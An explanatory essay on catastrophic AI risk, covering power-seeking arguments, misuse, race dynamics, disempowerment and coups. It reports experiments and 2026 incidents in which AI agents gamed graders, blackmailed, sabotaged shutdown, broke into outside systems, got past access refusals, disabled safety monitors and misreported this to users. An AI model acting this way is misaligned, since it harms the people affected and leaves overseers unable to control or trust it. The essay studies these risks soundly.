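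The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Carlsmith credits the philosopher David Chalmers with the point that intelligence and certain goals could still tend to occur together. Language models may be an example, because they learn skills from human writing and may pick up human values from it too. This is a reason for hope, but the effect depends on how developers train the models, and it could weaken as more of the models' ability comes from trial and error with rewards.

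### Why many goals favour the same means

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro used the example of a chess robot to show how a harmless goal could lead to harmful behaviour. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he argued that such a robot would resist being switched off, because it can't play chess when it is off. He argued that it would also break into other computers and take resources that could help it play, even if nobody had programmed it to value survival or wealth. In the paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), he called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them.

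Bostrom named the general idea instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give reasons to seek the same means. He discussed five of them:

- staying in operation, since an agent can usually do more for its goal while it is running
- keeping its present goal, since a future version with another goal wouldn't pursue this one
- better reasoning and more knowledge
- better technology
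- more resources, such as energy and computing hardware

The second matters especially for alignment, because developers correct a misaligned system by changing its goal. Omohundro imagines changing an agent that loves books into one that burns them. That change would be a disaster by the agent's original values, so the agent has a reason to prevent it. A misaligned model would have the same reason to stop its developers from retraining it.

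Even a modest goal can lead an agent to seek unlimited resources. In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can keep using more resources to recheck the count, since each check makes it slightly more certain. This assumes that the agent gives up nothing to get the resources and has nothing better to do. Bostrom also says that seeking more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to use them efficiently or that competes with others of similar strength.

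Thorstad mainly objects that this argument supports less than people think. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Hardly anyone denies the first, but the third doesn't follow from it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

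Thorstad is right, so instrumental convergence isn't enough on its own. Whether an AI system would rob the bank depends on whether it has scruples like his and how much they weigh against its other goals. This is a strong reply to the claim that nearly any goal makes a capable system dangerous. It is less reassuring when developers have tried to give a system scruples but can't tell whether they succeeded.

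### A theorem about staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into mathematics. Consider an agent with two options. If it lets people switch it off, there is one possible outcome. If it stays on, it can choose among three others. Give each of the four outcomes a random reward between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. Each is then equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of the four require the agent to stay on, so

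P(staying on is optimal) = 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%

If staying on gave access to 99 outcomes, the probability would be 99%. The agent stays on because the outcome with the highest reward usually requires it, even though the agent places no value on survival in itself.

The theorem also works without random rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. In 6 of these, the 10 goes to the switched-off outcome, and in the other 18 it goes to one that requires the agent to stay on. Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Roughly, if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, at least as many assignments favour the first action as favour the second.

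"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, measured by the average reward an agent could get across many possible reward functions. In the small example, the switched-off position has a power of 0.5, the average of one random reward. The position with three outcomes has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three random rewards. The paper also applies the theorem to the video game Pac-Man, where the game ends if a ghost catches the player, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, though few of them resemble the game's actual scoring.

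The theorem assumes that the agent faces a finite number of situations, can observe them fully and always makes the best possible choice. The results about shutdown also assume that the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. An agent that cared only about its next reward would have no general preference for staying on. If switching off and staying on each led to one next situation with a random reward, it would be equally likely to choose either. Turner and colleagues say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI will seek power.

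Real AI systems rarely make the best possible choice, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to many imperfect ways of making decisions. Roughly, what matters is that changing the agent's goal can redirect it towards different outcomes. A bigger problem is that a model doesn't necessarily pursue the reward used to train it, as the agent that collected keys shows. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), therefore applies the prediction to trained systems only insofar as they optimise that reward.

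Thorstad shows that the result depends heavily on how one counts outcomes. Suppose that instead of switching an agent off, people send it to "Dreamland", a set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that it can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and staying on leads to three outcomes, the best of the twelve is in Dreamland 75% of the time. The same reasoning then predicts that most agents will go to Dreamland willingly. The natural reply is that a sensible agent would regard all nine states as much the same. Thorstad sympathises, but says that accepting this reply means giving up the method of counting outcomes that produced the original result.

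So the 75% isn't a forecast of how often real systems would resist shutdown. But Dreamland doesn't remove Omohundro's simpler reason to expect resistance. An agent with a goal about the outside world can't advance that goal while it is switched off, even if it is dreaming.

### Can we count possible goals?

Some people make a similar argument about the goals that training produces. A model with the intended goal behaves well in training, but so does a model with almost any other long-term goal, if it understands that good behaviour will lead its developers to release it. Because there are far more of these other goals, proponents conclude that a model that behaves well in training probably has one of them.

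The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in a 2024 essay, "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom", that similar reasoning would predict that neural networks can't learn anything useful. Suppose a network learns a yes-or-no rule from 20 of 30 possible cases. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer the other ten, and only one gets them all right. If training picked at random among the rules that fit the 20 cases, it would pick the correct one less than 0.1% of the time. Real networks do far better on new cases, so training doesn't pick at random.

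Thorstad makes a similar point about people. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and listing more crimes he could commit against her wouldn't make him more likely to commit one.

These replies are convincing, because the number of possible bad goals is very weak evidence of how likely training is to produce one. But they don't show that training produces the intended goal. Networks do best on cases that resemble their training data, and a system powerful enough to take control would be in a situation unlike any in its training. To estimate the risk, we would need to know which goals training tends to produce, and nobody knows this well yet.

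### Why the risk may grow with capability

Most technologies get safer as engineers learn from failures. AI might not, because greater capability can weaken the safeguards that people rely on.

As AI systems become more capable, people can check less of what they do. A computer could check every line of the Riemann proof, including the parts that Levent Alpöge doesn't yet understand, but most work can't be checked this way. A government that asked an ASI for an economic plan might understand the plan no better than Alpöge understands the proof, and would have no program to verify it.

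A more capable system may also be able to tell tests from real use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) calls this situational awareness, meaning that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. If a system passes 1,000 tests without a failure, we can normally be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. But this assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. If the system behaves differently when it recognises a test, the 1,000 passes are weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

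Harmful failures can also become more common as people give AI systems more work. Suppose that better training makes serious misbehaviour ten times less likely on each task, but the number of tasks grows a thousandfold. There would then be 100 times as many cases of serious misbehaviour. Each case may also do more damage, because companies tend to give capable systems more permissions.

Even if a system's goal stays the same, greater capability can change how it behaves. Suppose a misaligned system has a 60% chance of achieving its goal by cooperating with people. If it tries to seize control, it has a probability p of succeeding, which would guarantee its goal. If it fails, people shut it down and it achieves nothing. A system that cared only about this goal would cooperate as long as p was below 60%. If p were 1%, it would behave perfectly, perhaps for years. If upgrades then raised p to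 70%, it would try to take over. Carlsmith describes the same possibility and adds that p could also rise for outside reasons, such as other AI systems having already disrupted society.

A safety method may have to work the first time it is used on an AI system capable of taking over. Developers can test the method on weaker systems and learn from any failures, but they need it most for the stronger one, and if it fails then, people may not get another chance.

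Alignment may improve along with capability, because more capable models are better at understanding what people want and developers can use them to find faults in other models. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its permissions, while an earlier model often did. Failures caused by incompetence should become rarer as models improve. But if a system has the wrong goal, greater capability makes it better at pursuing that goal. A falling failure rate in tests could also mean that models are getting better at recognising tests rather than better aligned.

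People would probably get some warning. Carlsmith thinks it is plausible that misaligned systems will first cause smaller disasters, for example by stealing money or seizing control of infrastructure, and that people will contain these. Recalls, new laws or even international bans could follow, much as nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to use less nuclear power. But misaligned systems might avoid giving such warnings, and if AI research accelerates, people will have less time to act on them. Safer methods may also cost more or make systems less useful, which would put careful companies at a disadvantage.

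### From 5% to near certainty

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that also make plans and understand what power would let them do.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
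|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still seem attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This leads to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all people | 40% | 5.4% |
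| That is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published the total of about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He wrote *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) as he left a grantmaking organisation to help design Claude's character. In it, he gave a double-digit probability that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future.

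The total is sensitive to small changes. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises it to 12%. Someone who now considers the first two certain, because companies are already building capable agents as fast as they can, gets about 10% without changing the others. Carlsmith's own totals ranged from about 1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones.

Multiplying many probabilities can also be misleading. People hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%, so dividing an argument into more steps tends to lower the final probability. A catastrophe could also happen even if some of the six premises are false. On the other hand, Carlsmith suspects that detailed stories about the future are usually wrong, and he notes that most of the people he discusses AI risk with already worry about it.

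In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that an ASI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They say developers can't choose a model's goals because they grow it through training instead of designing it. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes and gave them a taste for sweet, energy-rich food. People then invented sweeteners with no calories. They predict that an ASI's goals would also differ from what its training rewarded, and that the world that best satisfied those goals would have no people in it.

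In Carlsmith's terms, Yudkowsky and Soares consider the third, fourth and fifth premises nearly certain for an ASI. Giving each of these a probability of 95% raises the overall probability from 5% to 42%. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether anyone will build such systems by 2070.

The comparison with evolution doesn't justify that much confidence. It shows that selection can produce goals that differ from what it rewards, but not that an AI's goals would differ enough to be deadly. Developers can also test a model for unwanted behaviour and retrain it, which evolution couldn't do, and they can train it on human writing. The argument that people would get only one chance is stronger, but how much it matters depends on how much the first system able to take over differs from earlier ones. Most of what developers learn from weaker systems should still apply if capability grows in small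 steps, but much of it may not if recursive self-improvement produces a large jump.

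## How could AI cause a disaster without goals of its own?

AI systems could contribute to a disaster even if they only did what people asked. Criminals or governments could use them as weapons. Competing developers could skip safety work that all of them consider necessary. People could hand over so much work to AI that they lose their influence over society. A few people could also use AI to take power from everyone else.

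### Misuse and uplift

The extra ability that AI gives an attacker is called uplift. One way to measure it is to divide an attacker's chance of success with AI by the chance without it, but this ratio alone doesn't show how great the danger is. If AI raises the chance of success from one in a million to one in 100,000, the uplift is tenfold, but if 100 people tried, they would almost certainly all fail. The danger also depends on how many people try and how much damage one success does.

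Biological weapons are a particular concern because one successful attack could kill a huge number of people. Language models do very well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes practical skill that is hard to learn from text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models help beginners with this practical work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that simulate the work of producing a virus. Of these, 77 were randomly chosen to use frontier models without misuse filters as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet.

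Four people with AI (5.2%) and five with the internet but no AI (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the trial could easily have missed a real benefit because so few people succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of success from the internet group's rate, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

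Models from mid-2025 therefore probably gave beginners at most modest help. The trial is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and can spot a model's mistakes. It is also weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

Anthropic's ratings of its later models are less reassuring. In September 2026, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached the lower of two risk thresholds, for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for help with new kinds. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. These ratings are a company's judgements about its own products, and they don't measure how much a model would help a real attacker. Still, more capable models will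 tend to help attackers more unless filters and access controls improve too.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

AI already helps people carry out cyberattacks. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers combine software made for testing an organisation's own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC saw no new kinds of weakness in these attacks, but the AI agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. It said standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

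On December 5 the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI since at least October against critical infrastructure, governments and law enforcement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* describes recent intrusions into an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and systems at the Agriculture Department. US officials suspect hackers affiliated with China, which denies the allegation. People still direct the tools, as Mynet's *FBI'dan yapay zeka uyarısı geldi* notes, but they need less time and skill. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) reports that some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

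Frontier models can do more than these attacks required. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that the models ran without their usual safeguards and that the result doesn't show they could evade a capable security team. But if models this strong become as cheap and easy to get as the ones attackers use now, good security practice may not be enough to stop attacks.

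Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. In the pilot of a British project, frontier AI found hundreds of potential flaws in government code, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several lasting advantages that defenders have. For example, they design their own networks and can watch what happens on them. But attackers choose when to strike and need to succeed only once.

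Thorough searching helps attackers a lot when defences are weak. Suppose a company has 200 services connected to the internet, and each has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw. An attacker who checks ten by hand has about a 10% chance of finding one. An AI agent that checks all 200 has an 87% chance. If the company uses AI to make flaws ten times rarer, the agent's chance falls to 18%, which is still higher than the human attacker's original 10%.

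Finding flaws also doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes them. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports the NCSC's warning that searching for flaws with AI helps only organisations with the staff and procedures to deal with the results. Rushed repairs can also do damage. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* attributes November outages that hit banks and US air traffic control to organisations hurrying out updates to stay ahead of AI attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to limit the harm from AI, but here it works against defenders.

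David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet reliable. That seems right. In the longer term, more capable AI could make software safer by helping developers find and fix most flaws before release. It is less likely to give similar protection against biological threats, because protecting billions of people is much harder than updating software.

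### Why competing developers may cut safety work

A developer can take risks that it would prefer nobody took. Suppose two developers are racing to build a powerful system, and finishing first is worth 100 points. If both do full safety work, or both cut it, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one cuts it, its chance rises to 80%. Each developer that cuts safety work also adds ten percentage points to the probability of a disaster, in which both developers would lose 200 points each.

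If only one developer cuts, it can expect 80 points from the race minus 20 for the risk of disaster, or 60. The other can expect 20 minus 20, or 0. If both cut, each can expect 50 minus 40, or 10.

| | B does full safety work | B cuts safety work |
|---|---|---|
| **A does full safety work** | A: 50, B: 50 | A: 0, B: 60 |
| **A cuts safety work** | A: 60, B: 0 | A: 10, B: 10 |

Each developer gains 10 points by cutting, whatever the other does. Both therefore cut and end up with 10 points each, when they could have had 50 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither developer is reckless or mistaken about the danger, because each gets the whole benefit of its own shortcut and bears only half of the resulting loss.

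A promise to be careful doesn't solve the problem, since each developer still gains by breaking it. Several other changes would:

- **Penalties.** A fine of more than 10 points for cutting safety work would make full safety work the better choice. If inspectors caught only half of the violations, the fine would have to be more than 20.
- **Faster safety work.** If cutting alone raised the chance of winning only to 60%, it would no longer be worth the added risk.
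- **A higher estimate of the danger.** If both developers thought a disaster would cost them 400 points instead of 200, each would do full safety work out of self-interest.

Real competition is in some ways less bleak than the table. Companies compete repeatedly, so they can reward or punish each other's behaviour, and customers will pay for reliable systems. Companies also don't always cut safety testing. OpenAI, for example, slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to do more of it. But there are more than two developers, and governments are competing too, which makes agreements harder to reach and enforce.

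More capable AI increases both the prize for developers and the harm from a disaster. If both became ten times as large, each developer would still gain by cutting safety work, but both developers would lose 400 points from the race to the bottom instead of 40. Capable AI could also reduce the danger by speeding up safety work, but only if developers used it for that.

### Gradual disempowerment

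People could lose control of their future even if no AI system sought power and every system did its job well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make this argument about economies, governments and cultures in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

They start by observing that these institutions serve people fairly well, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and the institutions can't function without people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders. Ideas need people to spread them, so an ideology that destroys its followers tends to die out.

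AI could remove this dependence. Businesses that let AI make decisions quickly may outcompete those that insist on human approval. Suppose the two kinds of business start equal in size, but the first grows 10% a year and the second 5%. After 30 years, the first kind accounts for 80% of the total, even if no business has changed its policy or gone bankrupt. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens, like some governments that live on oil revenue today.

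When people lose influence in one area, they then lose it in others. Businesses with fewer human workers can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. In a mild version, people are rich but have little say in what happens. In a severe one, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

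One reply is that institutions adapt, as they did when industrial countries responded to the factory system with labour laws, trade unions and public pensions. Voters could respond to AI by taxing it, giving every citizen a share in AI companies, or reserving certain decisions for people. AI could also help ordinary people understand policies and organise. If adoption is slow, there will be time to try these measures and correct mistakes.

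Kulveit and colleagues answer that a remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, those people depend on a state that no longer depends on them. This is a real danger, but dependence doesn't always mean powerlessness. Retired people in many democracies live largely on public pensions and still have a lot of political influence, because they vote. (It helps them that the workers who pay for the pensions expect to retire too, which would not be true of AI systems.)

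*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption needs defending, because investment in AI might fall if mass unemployment destroyed demand or caused unrest.

Relying on adaptation is risky because the warning could come late. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. Voters would have little reason to demand protection while their pay was rising, and they would have less power to get it once their pay had collapsed. It would therefore help to track other signs, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

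The mechanism is plausible, but the argument doesn't show how likely it is. More capable AI increases the danger, because people keep this kind of influence only as long as they are hard to replace. Aligning individual AI systems better wouldn't be enough to remove the danger, since each could faithfully serve a company or government that no longer needed people.

### Could a small group seize power?

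AI could also concentrate power much faster. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country. *AI-enabled coups* describes leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and includes established democracies among the countries at risk.

At present, a plot needs many people, and any of them might refuse or expose it. If it needs 20 people and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing or exposing it, all 20 go along with it only about 12% of the time. If AI systems replace 18 of them, both remaining people go along with it 81% of the time.

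Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone who helps develop an AI system could give it a secret loyalty that would remain after an army or government adopted it. A few people could also get exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at strategy, weapons design or hacking. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) adds that people could also seize power without a military coup. A private group could build its own armed force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks on power.

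The argument that society can adapt is weaker here. Laws take years to pass, which is too slow to stop a coup that might take days, so protections would have to be in place beforehand. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse and audit their systems for secret loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

If alignment means perfect obedience, it could make a coup easier, because AI systems would carry out illegal orders that soldiers might refuse. Developers could train the systems to refuse such orders, but plotters who controlled the training could remove this behaviour.

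Preventing coups also conflicts with preventing other kinds of misuse. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, so that no small group has a monopoly on them. But with wider access, more people could use the systems for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Sharing them with a limited number of courts, legislatures and independent auditors would provide a check on the systems' owners without giving everyone access.

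## What do experiments and incidents show about the risk so far?

Philosophers worked out most of the argument for loss of control before any AI system was capable enough to test it on. Some of the behaviour they predicted has since appeared, first in experiments and then, in 2026, in agents that broke into other organisations' computers. Researchers disagree about whether this behaviour comes from dangerous tendencies that will grow with capability or from agents being too persistent at the tasks people gave them. The experiments may also be so contrived that almost any model would misbehave in them.

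### Do models learn to please the grader?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the grader scores a model's attempts. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that aims for high scores looks just like one that aims to help. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by giving models false beliefs about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished at any cost. Both copies then got a programming task that they needed a certain tool to finish, and they had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

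The models were snapshots from a single training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Grader supposedly rewards finishing | Grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the grader's supposed preference roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by about 68 late in training. The late snapshot already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents changed its behavior only by making it honest when it expected the grader to reward honesty.

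Højmark and colleagues used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, to check whether later snapshots simply absorb documents better. The effect grew clearly during training only when the documents described a conflict that involved the grader. It hardly changed when the conflict was between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and EU law. The method also gave sensible results for models with known habits. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

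The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training still comes from one run and mostly from short programming tasks. On two of the four main tests, the growth was smaller and less certain. But newer models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when it wrote nothing about grading.

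A habit can spread in training even if nobody means to reward it. Suppose a model tries to guess what the grader will check in 20% of its attempts, and these attempts succeed 60% of the time, while the others succeed 40% of the time. If training reinforced attempts in proportion to their success, the share of attempts that include guessing would rise to 27% after one round and about 94% after ten. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a toy model where the reward depends only on the quality of an action. A trait spread if it tended to accompany good actions and declined if it tended to accompany bad ones. A trait that no action displayed couldn't spread.

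"Toward a Science of RL Dynamics", a December 2026 paper by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. If a developer divides training evenly among 1,000 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them gets a thousandth of the practice, but working out what the grader rewards can help with all of them. Thorstad's hope that broader training makes large errors less likely may therefore hold for narrow tricks but not for reward seeking.

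### Can one bad habit spread to others?

In "Emergent Misalignment", a 2025 paper, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. On a small set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave people. The original model never gave such answers to these questions. The researchers had selected the questions to bring out the effect, which was much weaker on a broader set.

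The most informative result came from a comparison model trained on the same insecure code, but in examples where users had asked for it, for instance to teach a class on security. This model did not give hostile answers. The first model therefore seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant it was, as well as how to write insecure code.

Later in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward hacking can have a similar effect. They let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks taken from Anthropic's training. The model then tried to sabotage code meant for safety research in 12% of trials. One remedy is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that it doesn't associate cheating with being a bad assistant. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial solution, because models trained this way can still generalise in undesirable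 ways.

These results make faulty tests more serious than they seem. A developer who accidentally rewards a model for special exceptions in booking software might also make it less trustworthy at other work. Good habits might spread in the same way, which would be a reason to be optimistic about training models on examples of good character.

### Blackmail, shutdown and talking apes

The best-known staged tests come from Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" (June 2025). Anthropic gave 16 models a goal and access to email in simulated companies. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints parts of Anthropic's account, including the finding that models from every major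 provider tested were sometimes willing to do harm. Anthropic added that it knew of no such case in real use.

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran a simpler test in 2025. It asked models to solve easy mathematics problems and to allow themselves to be shut down if a message said that a shutdown was coming. Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* reports that OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Models from Google, xAI and Anthropic always complied, though 100 runs without sabotage only show that the failure rate is probably below about 3%. Palisade suspected that training on mathematics and programming had accidentally rewarded getting around obstacles more than following instructions.

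*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares research of this kind to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. Several teams reported that chimpanzees could use sign language. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim was largely copying his teachers. The paper warns AI researchers against the same mistakes: attributing human traits too readily, relying on anecdotes and lacking a clear theory.

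Their criticism applies strongly to the blackmail test. Its designers left the model few other ways to stay in operation, so 96% isn't an estimate of how often models blackmail people. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues more generally that people easily misread such tests, because researchers deliberately add threats and conflicting instructions. A language model might just be continuing a story whose next event is obvious. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and only 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested, which counts against that explanation.

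One reply is that the model's inner state matters less here than it did for Nim. Nim's signs were not language if he didn't understand them, but a blackmail email still reaches its victim if the model that sent it was only playing a role. The better reply is to do more careful experiments. Højmark and colleagues stated a hypothesis in advance, used comparison groups and tried their method on models whose aims they already knew, which meets much of what Summerfield and colleagues ask for. In 2026, agents also misbehaved in situations that nobody had designed to provoke misbehaviour.

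### The incidents of 2026

The most serious incident happened in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models under reduced safeguards. The agents used the internet and contacted one another without permission, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face but did not affect OpenAI's customers. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed some training runs.

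Agents had been leaving messages for one another since May 12, but the security alert that exposed the whole operation didn't come until July 19. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the agents were out again two days after staff first cleaned up the affected system. One internal team had noticed some of the messages in late May, but the people who handled the problem in early July didn't realise how significant the messages were.

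A search for similar cases turned up more. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 by mid-October, most of which happened in May or June and were found months later. In one, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that nobody had given it. In another, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. In both cases, the model wrote down doubts about whether this was allowed or ethical, and then went ahead.

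The breach of a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, had the largest political consequences. On June 18, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in an internal test. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal refused some of the agent's requests and the agent found a way around the refusal. It saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company discovered the breach in August but did not tell the government until September 10, when it emailed a public mailbox.

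Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". But the government opened a forensic investigation and set up a taskforce, which will consider whether anyone broke the law. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds that the taskforce will examine why the government's systems failed to detect the breach.

In October, two OpenAI agents weakened the monitoring meant to catch this kind of behaviour. Someone had told the first not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and the agent took this to cover security alerts too. The second removed a safety monitor while copying existing code, then told its user it hadn't. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that OpenAI did not class either case among its most severe. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their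 own safety monitors* adds that the company had seen several agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state's claim that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state uses the term more loosely than it is used in the theoretical argument, since OpenAI stopped the agents once it understood what they were doing.

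Known cases of serious harm are rare, but published incidents are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's warning that its reports cover individual instances. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a database that leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, can't rule out much worse cases that companies missed or kept quiet. Tests give some idea of the rate of milder misbehaviour, and attempts to cheat are common in them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview attempted to cheat on 7.8% of its tests and GPT-5.6 Sol on 12.6%.

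### Is it just over-persistence?

The mildest explanation is that agents try too hard to finish their tasks. OpenAI has suggested that the monitoring cases may be an example of this "benign" over-persistence but says it has no satisfying explanation yet, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

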